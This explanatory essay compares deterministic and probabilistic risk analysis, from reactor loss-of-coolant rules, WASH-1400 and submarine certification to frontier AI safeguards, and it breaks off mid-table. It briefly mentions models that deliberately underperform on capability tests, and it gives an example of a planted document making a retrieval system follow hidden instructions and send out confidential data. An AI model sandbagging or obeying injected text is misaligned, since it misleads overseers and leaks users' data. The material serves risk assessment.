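# Deterministic and probabilistic approaches to safety, applied to frontier AI

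## How engineers show that a dangerous system is safe enough

Engineers have two main ways of showing that a dangerous system, such as a nuclear reactor, is safe enough to operate. In deterministic safety analysis, they choose a list of severe events, assume each one happens, and use pessimistic assumptions to show that the system stays within fixed limits. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they list the ways an accident could happen, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and compare the resulting risk with the level a regulator accepts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has generally relied on deterministic analysis and has used PRA alongside it since the 1970s.

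Both methods are now part of the debate about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and governments need a way to decide whether such a model is safe enough to release, and researchers have looked to nuclear power and other hazardous industries for an example to follow. The two methods are easiest to compare when engineers apply them to the same accident, and the standard case is a reactor that loses its cooling water.

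### Assuming that the pipe breaks

In a water-cooled reactor, water carries heat away from uranium fuel held in thousands of thin metal tubes, whose metal is called the cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. Even after the chain reaction stops, the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat. Without water, the cladding heats up and reacts with steam, which makes it brittle and releases hydrogen. Reactors therefore have an emergency core cooling system, a set of pumps, tanks and pipes that forces fresh water in when the normal supply is lost.

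A deterministic analyst assumes that a pipe has broken, without first asking how likely that is. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* defines the accident as a loss of coolant through breaks of any size, up to a complete severing of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling circuit, with water escaping from both ends. The analyst has to calculate what happens for enough break sizes and locations to be confident of having found the worst one.

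An accident of this kind, which a plant must be able to withstand, is called a design-basis accident. The full set of such events forms part of the plant's design basis. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (1999), from the US industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), reproduces the legal definition of design basis, which also covers the function each part of the plant has to perform and the numerical values that bound its design. For natural hazards, under *Appendix A to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, designers choose the event by starting from the most severe earthquake, flood or storm in the historical record for the area, then adding a margin because the record is short and imprecise. Anything more severe than the chosen events, or different in kind, is a beyond-design-basis event, such as the tsunami that flooded the Fukushima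 plant in Japan in 2011.

The analyst next needs a definition of survival. An acceptance criterion is a fixed limit that the analysis must show the plant does not exceed. For the loss of coolant there are five:

- The hottest cladding stays at or below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).
- Oxidation nowhere consumes more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness.
- The reaction of metal with water or steam yields no more than 1 per cent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
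- The core keeps a shape that water can still cool.
- Cooling continues for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires it.

People often describe the first of these loosely as a limit on fuel temperature, but it applies to the cladding, the metal around the fuel. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026), an Idaho National Laboratory history of the US rules, found that regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as substitutes for the aim in the fourth item, a core that water can cool. A temperature limit is therefore useful only as long as staying below it keeps the core coolable. This matters again because US companies want to keep fuel in reactors for longer, and fuel used this way can fragment and spill out of its cladding during an accident.

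### Margin, single failures and successive barriers

Engineers keep a safety margin between the conditions they expect and the point of failure, to allow for error and ignorance. Much of this margin comes from pessimistic assumptions in their calculations. *Appendix K to Part 50* of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets out the traditional method for nuclear reactors. The analyst normally assumes that the reactor has been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, in case the instruments read low, and takes the heat from fission products to be 1.2 times the value in a 1971 industry standard. For certain pipe breaks, the analyst must treat all the emergency water that enters during the first phase of the accident as if it had run straight out through the hole. Once a spot on the fuel cladding has dried out during that phase, the analyst may not assume that efficient boiling resumes there,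 even if the calculated conditions seem to justify it.

Together, these assumptions describe a reactor in worse condition than a real one is likely to be. If the calculated temperature stays below 2,200 °F, the real temperature should therefore be even lower, though engineers can't tell from this calculation how much lower.

Besides the broken pipe, the analyst must assume "the most damaging single failure" of the emergency cooling equipment, and may count only on what still works afterwards. This is the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety function to work even when any one component has failed. A plant with only one emergency pump cannot meet it, but two pumps are enough if either is strong enough alone and they do not depend on the same valve or cable. The Code of Federal Regulations counts several failures that stem from a single occurrence as one failure, so the safety function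 must survive all of them together.

Several barriers can fail at once for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Two pumps of the same make may share a manufacturing defect, for example, or one technician may have adjusted both wrongly. The appendix dates from 1971, but its introduction still lists systematic, simultaneous failures of duplicate parts in reactor protection and control systems among the matters for which the NRC has not yet settled specific design requirements. The appendix does call for protection systems to use equipment that works on different principles, as far as is practical.

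The pumps are part of a broader approach called defence in depth, which uses several successive barriers so that no single failure leads to disaster. In a reactor, the first barrier is the cladding, which holds the radioactive material in. The second is the closed circuit of vessel and pipes around it, and the third is a containment building, which must be "essentially leak-tight". A pipe break immediately opens the second barrier. The emergency pumps then protect the first, and the containment has to hold if they do not fully succeed. The containment's designers must leave margin for sources of energy omitted from the calculation and for the limited experience of such accidents.

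The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters, says in *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) that the purpose of the analysis is to confirm that the plant's equipment and operators can together keep releases of radioactive material below acceptable limits. For each event on the list, the analysis concludes either that they can or that they can't.

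### The same accident as a probability

A probabilistic analyst asks how often the same pipe is likely to break. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sets out the steps. The analyst first names the outcome to avoid, usually damage to the reactor core, and then lists the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a pipe break. For each event, the analyst estimates how often it happens, works out which combinations of further failures would lead to core damage, and calculates how probable those combinations are.

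An event tree lays out these possibilities as branches. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists by a critic of the nuclear industry, gives a simple example in which the first event could be the rupture of a pipe connected to the reactor. A smaller tree, with invented numbers and less equipment than a real plant has, is enough to show the arithmetic. In this tree, the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years on average, and the plant has two emergency pumps. Either pump alone can cool the core, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed.

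| After the break | Probability, given a break | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pump works | 99 in 100 | 0.00099 | Core stays cool |
| First pump fails, second works | 99 in 10,000 | 0.0000099 | Core stays cool |
| Both pumps fail | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000001 | Core damage |

The last line is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million per year. Multiplying the two pump figures is correct only if the pumps fail independently, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

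Analysts often use a fault tree to derive figures like the 1 in 100 for a pump. While an event tree runs forward from the broken pipe, a fault tree runs backward from a failure to its possible causes. The analyst writes "the pump delivers no water" at the top and lists the ways this could happen below it: the motor does not start (say, 4 times in 1,000), a valve sticks (3 in 1,000), or the pump is out of service for repair (3 in 1,000). Because any one of these is enough and all are rare, the analyst can add their probabilities, which gives 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. Where an outcome needs several failures together, as when both pumps must fail, the analyst multiplies the probabilities instead.

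Drawing the causes in this way can reveal one that several failures share. Suppose both pumps also take their electricity from one switchboard, which fails once in every 1,000 demands. The probability of losing both pumps is then about 1 in 1,000 from the switchboard plus 1 in 10,000 from separate failures. Core damage becomes roughly eleven times as frequent, a little over 1 in a million per year, even though the pumps themselves are as reliable as before. The NRC's guide notes that analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable more than one component at once.

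A real assessment contains many initiating events and thousands of accident sequences. As the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains, analysts estimate the frequency of every sequence that ends in core damage and add them up. The total is the core damage frequency, the basic result of a Level 1 assessment. A Level 2 assessment estimates how often radioactive material would escape from the plant, and a Level 3 assessment estimates injuries and contaminated land. Uncertainty grows at the later levels because they depend on things like wind direction and how well an evacuation goes.

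Such frequencies are long-run averages, though readers easily mistake them for forecasts. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by NRC staff, gives the example of a plant that loses its outside electricity supply with a frequency of 0.05 per year. The intervals between power cuts average 20 years, but two cuts could come in the same month. For an event with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the average interval of 10,000 years is a theoretical quantity that no one will observe at a single plant. The frequency is useful for calculating the chance of the event within a given period, or of several failures together.

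A careful assessment also yields more than one number. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose analysts see a 5 per cent chance that the core damage frequency is below 1 in a million per year and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 1 in 10,000. Under the assumed distribution, the median is 1 in 100,000 and the mean is 2.7 in 100,000, because the small chance of a much higher frequency pulls the mean up. Under NRC guidance on changes to a plant's licence, staff should start from the mean.

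Regulators also need a benchmark for judging the total. Under the safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986, an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1 per cent of the prompt-death risks that Americans generally face. A matching goal covers cancer. Deaths are laborious to calculate, so the NRC often uses core damage frequency in place of the cancer goal. As with the temperature of the cladding, regulators check a quantity that is easier to calculate than the one they care about.

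### Risk as a list of scenarios

The definition of risk behind these assessments comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They argued that a risk analysis has to set out the ways in which things could go wrong, the probability of each, and the damage each would do. Every entry is therefore a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the complete set of them:

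R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability multiplied by consequence, as many people do, because this makes very different situations look equal. An accident that kills one person and has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year causes an average of 0.1 deaths per year. So does an accident that kills 10,000 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Few governments would treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the whole list of possible accidents and draw it as a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. They thought a single curve was not enough, because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies.

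They define a frequency as the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and a probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge. They use a lottery to fix what a given probability means. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being exactly as confident of it as of drawing a number no higher than 632 from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 tickets. An analyst can therefore give a probability to a one-off event that has never happened and for which no statistics exist, though the number may not deserve much trust.

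Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the danger causes harm. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. They wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards, more as an aid to thought than a formula for calculation. Adding safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

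### Why "deterministic" does not mean certain

A deterministic analysis supports a conditional claim: if this pipe breaks, one further component fails, and the physical models are sound, then the cladding stays below 2,200 °F. It does not show what happens after a second independent failure, or in an event that nobody put on the list. The word "deterministic" can therefore mislead people into thinking that the method proves a plant safe.

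The deterministic rules also use probability. The Code of Federal Regulations now lets operators either calculate a loss-of-coolant accident with the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K, or calculate it realistically, estimate the uncertainty, and show "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. Engineers call the realistic option best estimate plus uncertainty. Designers may also leave some mechanical effects of a pipe rupture, such as the whipping of the broken pipe, out of the design basis if the NRC accepts an analysis showing that the rupture is extremely improbable.

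Probabilistic analysis also depends on deterministic analysis. In the two-pump example, the claim that one pump is enough to cool the core comes from the kind of physical calculation a deterministic analyst makes. An error in that calculation would make every probability in the table unreliable.

Regulators now use both methods. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC encouraged wider use of PRA in a way that complements its deterministic approach and supports defence in depth. Siu and colleagues stress that PRA results are never the sole basis for a decision. Each method can also inform the other. For example, probabilistic studies drew attention to accidents in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power, and in 1988 the NRC responded with a fixed requirement that every plant be able to withstand such a blackout for a specified time. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk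 Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors and finds some mixture of the two methods in all five.

### What is different about a frontier AI model

A general-purpose AI model is a single computer system that people can use for many purposes, such as writing software, answering medical questions or operating other programs. Its developers train it on very large amounts of data instead of specifying its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. Touzet and colleagues emphasise that developers therefore have no complete blueprint of the system's internal logic. An engineer can read a pump's capacity from its specification, but a developer has no comparable document for checking whether a new model could help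 someone to grow a dangerous virus.

Developers and outside testers therefore have to find out what the model can do by testing it. They may ask it expert-level questions in biology, give it a practice computer network to break into, or compare how well people do a task with and without its help. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, for instance by giving it tools or several attempts. Poor elicitation can miss an ability that a determined user would later find. A good score can also be hard to interpret, since a single test often draws on several abilities.

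AI companies use such tests to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, using filters to block certain questions or answers, monitoring how people use it, and securing its weights against theft. Several leading companies have published safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A company might set a threshold at the point where a model could substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and promise not to release a model beyond that point without stricter filters.

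Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, which promotes formal risk modelling for AI, object that a capability score is not an estimate of risk. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it describes the hazard. To estimate risk, an analyst also needs a threat model, which describes a path from the model's ability to a harm, including who acts and how. The analyst must then estimate how likely that path is and how much damage it would do. Two models with identical scores can differ greatly in risk if one runs only on its developer's monitored servers and anyone can download the other.

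## The case for fixed scenarios and required barriers

Supporters of deterministic rules accept that accidents have probabilities. But when a system is dangerous, data on its failures are scarce, and the company seeking approval has a stake in the result, they would rather the regulator make the company show that its system survives a specified event than rely on an estimate that the event is unlikely. Aircraft certification works partly this way. A manufacturer must show that an aircraft can still climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, and, as Touzet and colleagues point out, this requirement applies however rare such a failure is.

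A pass-or-fail test is also easier to enforce than a risk estimate, because two inspectors with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. The US Navy relies on this in SUBSAFE, its programme for certifying that its submarines can dive safely.

### Certifying submarines without probabilities

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, where the spray short-circuited electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. Ice then blocked the compressed-air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

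The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that testing did not delay the vessel, and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints could have been bad, and the submarine sailed despite this warning.

The Navy set up SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking and limited it to keeping the hull watertight and making sure the crew can recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), a book on accident prevention, describes SUBSAFE's central rule that certification depends on "objective quality evidence". Such evidence is any statement of fact, in numbers or words, about the quality of a product or service, based on observations, measurements or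 tests that someone else can verify.

The evidence is mostly work records. Sullivan's examples include forms for each weld, pressure test results and records of mechanical assembly, signed by the worker who certifies that the job met the requirements. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. A weld without a record cannot count towards certification, even if it is sound.

The Navy does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence for certification because, as *Engineering a Safer World* explains, they usually cannot be verified. An inspector can remeasure a weld or repeat a pressure test, but nobody can check by observation a claim that flooding will sink a submarine once in 100,000 years of service. Probability has a place elsewhere in submarine safety, mostly for new technology with no track record. For example, Touzet and colleagues cite a study that estimated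 the likelihood of fires in new lithium-ion battery systems to help designers modify the systems.

Enforcement also depends on who holds authority. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A third office audits both. The safety requirements stay in force even when a manager complains that they will delay a new submarine.

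The loss record is good, though it needs careful interpretation. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA (2025), the Navy's shipbuilding and maintenance command, reported that no certified submarine had ever been lost.

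The average of one every three years makes the improvement look larger than it was. *Engineering a Safer World* lists 15 of the earlier losses, but 12 happened before the end of the Second World War and only three in the 18 years between then and the start of SUBSAFE. At that slower rate, the Navy would still have lost about ten more submarines by 2025. Better technology and training probably explain part of the difference. The loss of the Scorpion is weak evidence either way. The Navy had deferred its SUBSAFE inspections to shorten an overhaul, but the most likely cause of the sinking was one of the submarine's own torpedoes, and Sullivan said that the programme would not have prevented it.

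Fixed requirements can also weaken over time. A review in the mid-1980s found complacency after years of success, and Sullivan reported that people in the programme had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy responded with more independent oversight. A submarine can still lose its certification. *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2020) reports that the certification of the Vermont, a new vessel, was revoked in January 2020.

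### Margins for errors nobody has found

The second argument for the deterministic approach is that generous margins give some protection when the theory behind a verifiable test is wrong.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, a philosopher's account of engineering practice, develops this argument through the safety factor. This is usually the ratio of the greatest load a structure can bear without failing in a given way to the load it will actually carry. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 should, by calculation, hold twice the heaviest load it will meet in use. According to the engineering literature that Hansson reviews, the factor compensates for five things:

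- loads higher than the designer foresaw
- material worse than the designer foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

Engineers can often describe the variation in loads and materials with probability distributions. Even then, rare cases are difficult because the available measurements may fit several distributions equally well. Suppose samples of a metal have an average strength of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Two common distributions, the gamma and the lognormal, both put about a third of pieces below 90 units, so an ordinary set of tests would hardly distinguish them. But about 3 pieces in a million would be weaker than 40 units under the lognormal, compared with about 47 under the gamma. An engineer's estimate of how often very weak pieces occur therefore depends mostly on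 an arbitrary choice of distribution.

The remaining items on the list are harder still, because they concern mistakes in the analysis. Hansson doubts that a calculation can be accurately adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong. Extra strength doesn't require such an adjustment, because it helps against both heavy lorries and mistakes in the designer's arithmetic.

Hansson makes the same point about barriers with an imaginary ship. A shipbuilder presents a convincing design for an unsinkable vessel, and a risk analysis finds an extremely low probability of sinking. By that estimate, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save, and the money would save far more lives elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and a sinking without them would be disastrous. The builders of the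 Titanic trusted its watertight compartments and provided lifeboats for only about half the people aboard.

The argument supports having some margin, but it does not establish how much. If the possibility of error justifies lifeboats at any price, it could justify a second set too. A safety factor also normally applies to only one way of failing. A bridge with twice the strength it needs to carry traffic may still shake apart in the wind. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) treats the two approaches as complementary. It describes probabilistic assessment as particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, and safety factors as indispensable for dangers to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability.

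### Estimates that an interested party can lower

The third argument is about incentives. A company that wants to operate a plant usually knows more about it than the regulator, and a probability estimate contains many assumptions that the company can choose. In the earlier two-pump example, an analyst who left out the shared switchboard would make core damage look about eleven times rarer. A reviewer who did not know the wiring could easily miss the omission.

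Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety III* that the nuclear industry put more emphasis on probabilistic methods because it had to convince regulators and the public that its plants were safe, and could not wait the very long time needed to measure accident frequency directly. She adds that analysts reach very low accident probabilities by assuming that a disturbance, a failure of the protection system and a failure of the physical barriers are statistically independent. The organisations producing the estimates had a reason to want low numbers, and the independence assumption alone could produce them, although this does not show that the estimates were dishonest.

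Interested parties can also put pressure on fixed rules, as they did when the Scorpion's inspections were deferred. But in that case somebody had to set aside a known requirement, and investigators could later identify the decision and the official who made it, the Chief of Naval Operations. A favourable assumption among thousands of others in a risk model is much harder to find. This advantage of fixed rules is greatest when the regulator writes them. It largely disappears if a company writes its own requirements and can revise them when they become inconvenient.

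### Specifying an attacker to defeat

Nuclear regulators use the deterministic approach in its purest form where the danger comes from people. Unlike a failing pump, a saboteur can choose to act when it will do the most harm. Past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones. Touzet and colleagues note that in cybersecurity attackers adapt to new defences, so models built on old data soon go out of date, and that many victims never publish what happened.

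The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the safety goals it adopted in the 1980s. The policy's stated reason, quoted in *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021), was that there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk on these matters". The NRC covers sabotage and theft with deterministic requirements instead.

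The central requirement is the design-basis threat, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes as the maximum severity of attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. It has been in the NRC's regulations since 1979, and the agency reviews it regularly. The plant's operator must defend against this threat "with high assurance", however unlikely an attack is. Since a revision in 2007, operators have had to assume that attackers may form several teams and enter from several directions. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the revised rule covers attacks by land, by water and over the internet, and that it describes the attackers as "willing to kill or be killed".

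The requirement can be tested. At least once every three years, a mock attacking force tries to enter each plant's vital area and simulate damage to a set of key safety components. The exercise can expose a gap in the defences without anyone estimating how many terrorists there are.

Security planners can take a middle course between assuming a fixed attacker and estimating the likelihood of an attack. Smith and colleagues describe a method from Sandia National Laboratories that ranks attacks by how difficult they would be to carry out and how bad their consequences would be, so that planners can concentrate on those that are both easy and very harmful. Planners still need to judge difficulty, but they can do so by studying the plant's defences, whereas likelihood also depends on the intentions of people they know nothing about.

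AI developers face a similar problem in protecting model weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, each tied to a kind of attacker. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer can choose which attacker to withstand without estimating the chance that a foreign intelligence service will attack. However, RAND's levels are recommendations, while a nuclear operator must meet the design-basis threat to hold a US licence. The levels also describe attacks that a developer could probably stop, a weaker standard than "high assurance".

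### Guarantees against the worst AI harms

Touzet and colleagues apply the deterministic argument to AI models themselves. All five industries in their survey have some fixed requirements. Even banking firms, which manage most of their risks with probabilities, must pass stress tests that assume a severe recession or a sharp fall in the markets. The researchers conclude that AI should also have fixed requirements. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that a regulator should demand deterministic proof of safety for these.

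No engineering method can meet this demand if it is taken literally, since no safeguard eliminates a risk entirely and a proof covers only the conditions it assumes. The examples from other industries support a more modest demand, that the developer must show the system stays safe if certain events occur and may not argue that those events are improbable.

Touzet and colleagues also expect fixed guarantees to become necessary at about the level of capability where risk estimates become less reliable. At that level, models may get nearly full marks on the available tests, or may deliberately underperform on them, which researchers call sandbagging. If this is right, a regulator cannot plan to rely on estimates until the danger becomes extreme, because the estimates would be least reliable then.

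Nobody can yet supply the proof for a frontier model. Reactor engineers can rely on known physical laws, but no comparable theory predicts what a frontier model will do. Touzet and colleagues also doubt that anyone could draw up a complete list of accidents for such a model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems for which such proofs would be possible. The proposed system has three parts. A world model represents mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. These parts correspond roughly to the physical models, acceptance criteria and calculations of a reactor analysis. The guarantee shares the weakness of such an analysis, because the proof does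 not cover effects missing from the world model. The proposal also allows probabilistic guarantees, in which the verifier may prove an upper limit on the chance of a harm it cannot rule out.

The programme has not yet given regulators a guarantee they could use for a frontier model. In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues still described such guarantees as unavailable and called for more investment in the research. For now, the deterministic case is stronger for the measures around a model, such as the security of its weights, than for the model's behaviour. An inspector can test whether a mock attacker gets into a data centre, but nobody can yet test conclusively whether a model will ever help someone make a weapon.

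### Who decides which events are credible

Critics object that deterministic rules do not avoid probability. Someone has to decide which events go on the list, and the usual standard, that an event should be severe but "credible", is a judgement of probability without a number. Leveson, who is no enthusiast for probabilistic methods, concedes that engineers leave out events they consider too remote, such as a meteorite hitting the reader of her paper. Engineers then treat an excluded event as if it could not happen, but may have to install expensive equipment for one that is just likely enough to include.

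The design-basis threat shows how much can depend on this decision. The revised rule does not require plants to defend against air attacks. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that challenged the rule in court, objected that the NRC had included only threats against which an operator could reasonably be expected to defend. Under that standard, an attack could be left out because a private company couldn't manage it, even if it were both likely and catastrophic. Smith and colleagues make a related criticism of accident lists, citing a major 1975 US reactor study which they say showed that planning around a fixed set of events can overlook some important scenarios and spend too much on others.

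Defenders of fixed scenarios can reply that they need a much cruder judgement than a risk assessment does. An engineer can leave out meteorites by believing only that they are extremely rare, while an analyst who has to show that a plant meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year needs reasonably accurate figures for a great many failures. A regulator can also set the list before any company applies, publish it and apply it to everyone, and opponents can challenge it in court, as Public Citizen did. In a risk assessment, the applicant makes many of the judgements. Once an event is on the list, its low probability no longer justifies omitting the barrier.

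This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't solve the problem of omissions. Margins may help with events similar to those on the list, but they protect much less against events of a different kind. A regulator who has never estimated how likely the excluded events are also has little way of knowing their combined risk.

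## The case for estimating probabilities

Anyone who leaves an event off the list has judged it unlikely, and supporters of probabilistic methods want that judgement stated explicitly. Farmer (1967), a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, argued in *Siting Criteria – A New Approach* that there is no logical way to sort accidents into credible and incredible ones. An accident that sounds incredible may need only a few ordinary breakdowns at once, such as a worn part and a faulty instrument, and may be far more likely than the dramatic event at the head of the list.

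Farmer proposed that analysts plot the whole range of possible accidents by how often each would happen and how much radioactive iodine it would release. A sloping line marked the highest frequency a regulator should accept for each size of release. An accident that released ten times as much iodine had to be about thirty times rarer. A plant that stayed below the line still posed some risk, but everyone could see how much. A regulator who relies on a design-basis list also accepts some chance of disaster when licensing a plant, but doesn't state how large it is.

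Estimates also help engineers decide what to fix. In the earlier example of two emergency pumps fed by one switchboard, adding a third pump on the same switchboard would reduce the frequency of core damage by only about 9 per cent, while adding a second, separate switchboard would reduce it by about 90 per cent. Engineers applying the single-failure criterion would also have found the problem with the shared switchboard, but the criterion gives them no way to rank the weaknesses that remain once a plant complies.

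### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the first full probabilistic assessment of commercial reactors. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400, examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees to work out how accidents could happen at each. They took failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts from nuclear and other industrial records, and used their judgement where there were few records.

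The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. They expected most such accidents to cause few or no early deaths. They also found that the large pipe break, which was central to deterministic analysis, contributed only a small part of the risk. Small leaks, human errors and disturbances such as an interrupted water supply contributed more.

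The executive summary drew more attention than this ranking. It put the yearly chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at about 1 in a million, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people. Critics objected that the comparison left out later deaths from cancer. The team stated that its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

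The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study team had greatly understated the uncertainty in them. It blamed scarce data, weak treatment of common-cause failures and faulty statistics. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

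But Lewis's group had also endorsed event trees and fault trees and urged the NRC to use them more. It complained that regulators and researchers were still paying too little attention to small leaks, disturbances and human error.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

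The emergency pumps started automatically and worked, but the operators turned them down because a misleading instrument reading suggested there was too much water in the system. About half the core melted, although the containment held and little radioactive material escaped.

The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error, a kind of accident that WASH-1400 had ranked as a greater risk than a large pipe break. The equipment that engineers had designed for a large break was available, but people who misunderstood the situation cut it back. Official inquiries afterwards called for more work on accident probabilities, and the NRC began to take WASH-1400's method seriously again.

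The accident supported the study's ranking much more than its numbers. By then, American commercial reactors had operated for a combined few hundred years. At the study's estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, the chance of seeing one so soon was only about 2 per cent. The industry may have been unlucky, or the estimate may have been too low, and one accident is not enough to tell which.

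### Probabilities without a failure record

Apostolakis (1990) argued in *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems* that a probability expresses a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick had also held. An analyst can therefore estimate the probability of an accident even if it has never happened, starting from expert opinion and using the rules of probability to revise the estimate as test results and operating experience come in.

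*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI, using the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When a choice is unavoidable, and doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to use rough and disputed expert probabilities because nothing better exists. This is a good argument for making an estimate, but it does not show that the estimate will be accurate enough to justify a release.

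### Adapting the method to AI models

Nuclear analysts can estimate a plant's risk from the failure rates of its parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a modern AI model does not divide into parts in this way. It compares assessing one to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Its method therefore uses a guided search for hazards instead of component failure rates, and then estimates risk in broad bands.

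Assessors begin by recording which model they are assessing, what access they have to it and what period the assessment covers, such as one year. They then work through a catalogue with four main headings: the model's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they ask what harm would become possible if that feature reached its highest plausible level and everything else stayed fixed. They consider harm from both skill at dangerous tasks and poor performance on useful ones. In more thorough assessments, they also consider pairs of features, because some are more dangerous in combination. For example, knowledge of computer security is more dangerous in a model with privileged network access.

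Assessors next turn each hazard into a chain of events. In one example, an attacker plants a document in the collection that an AI system consults when answering questions. The system retrieves the document, follows instructions hidden in it and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors can build the chain forwards from a feature of the model or backwards from a harm, much as nuclear analysts do with event trees and fault trees.

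Assessors then estimate the probability of each link, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The table applies invented probabilities to a simplified example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a chain of three links.

| Link in the chain | Invented probability | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the dangerous ability | 1 in 2 | Capability tests |
| Someone misuses it, if it exists | 1 in 10 | Attempts to defeat the safeguards, monitoring of use, expert judgement |
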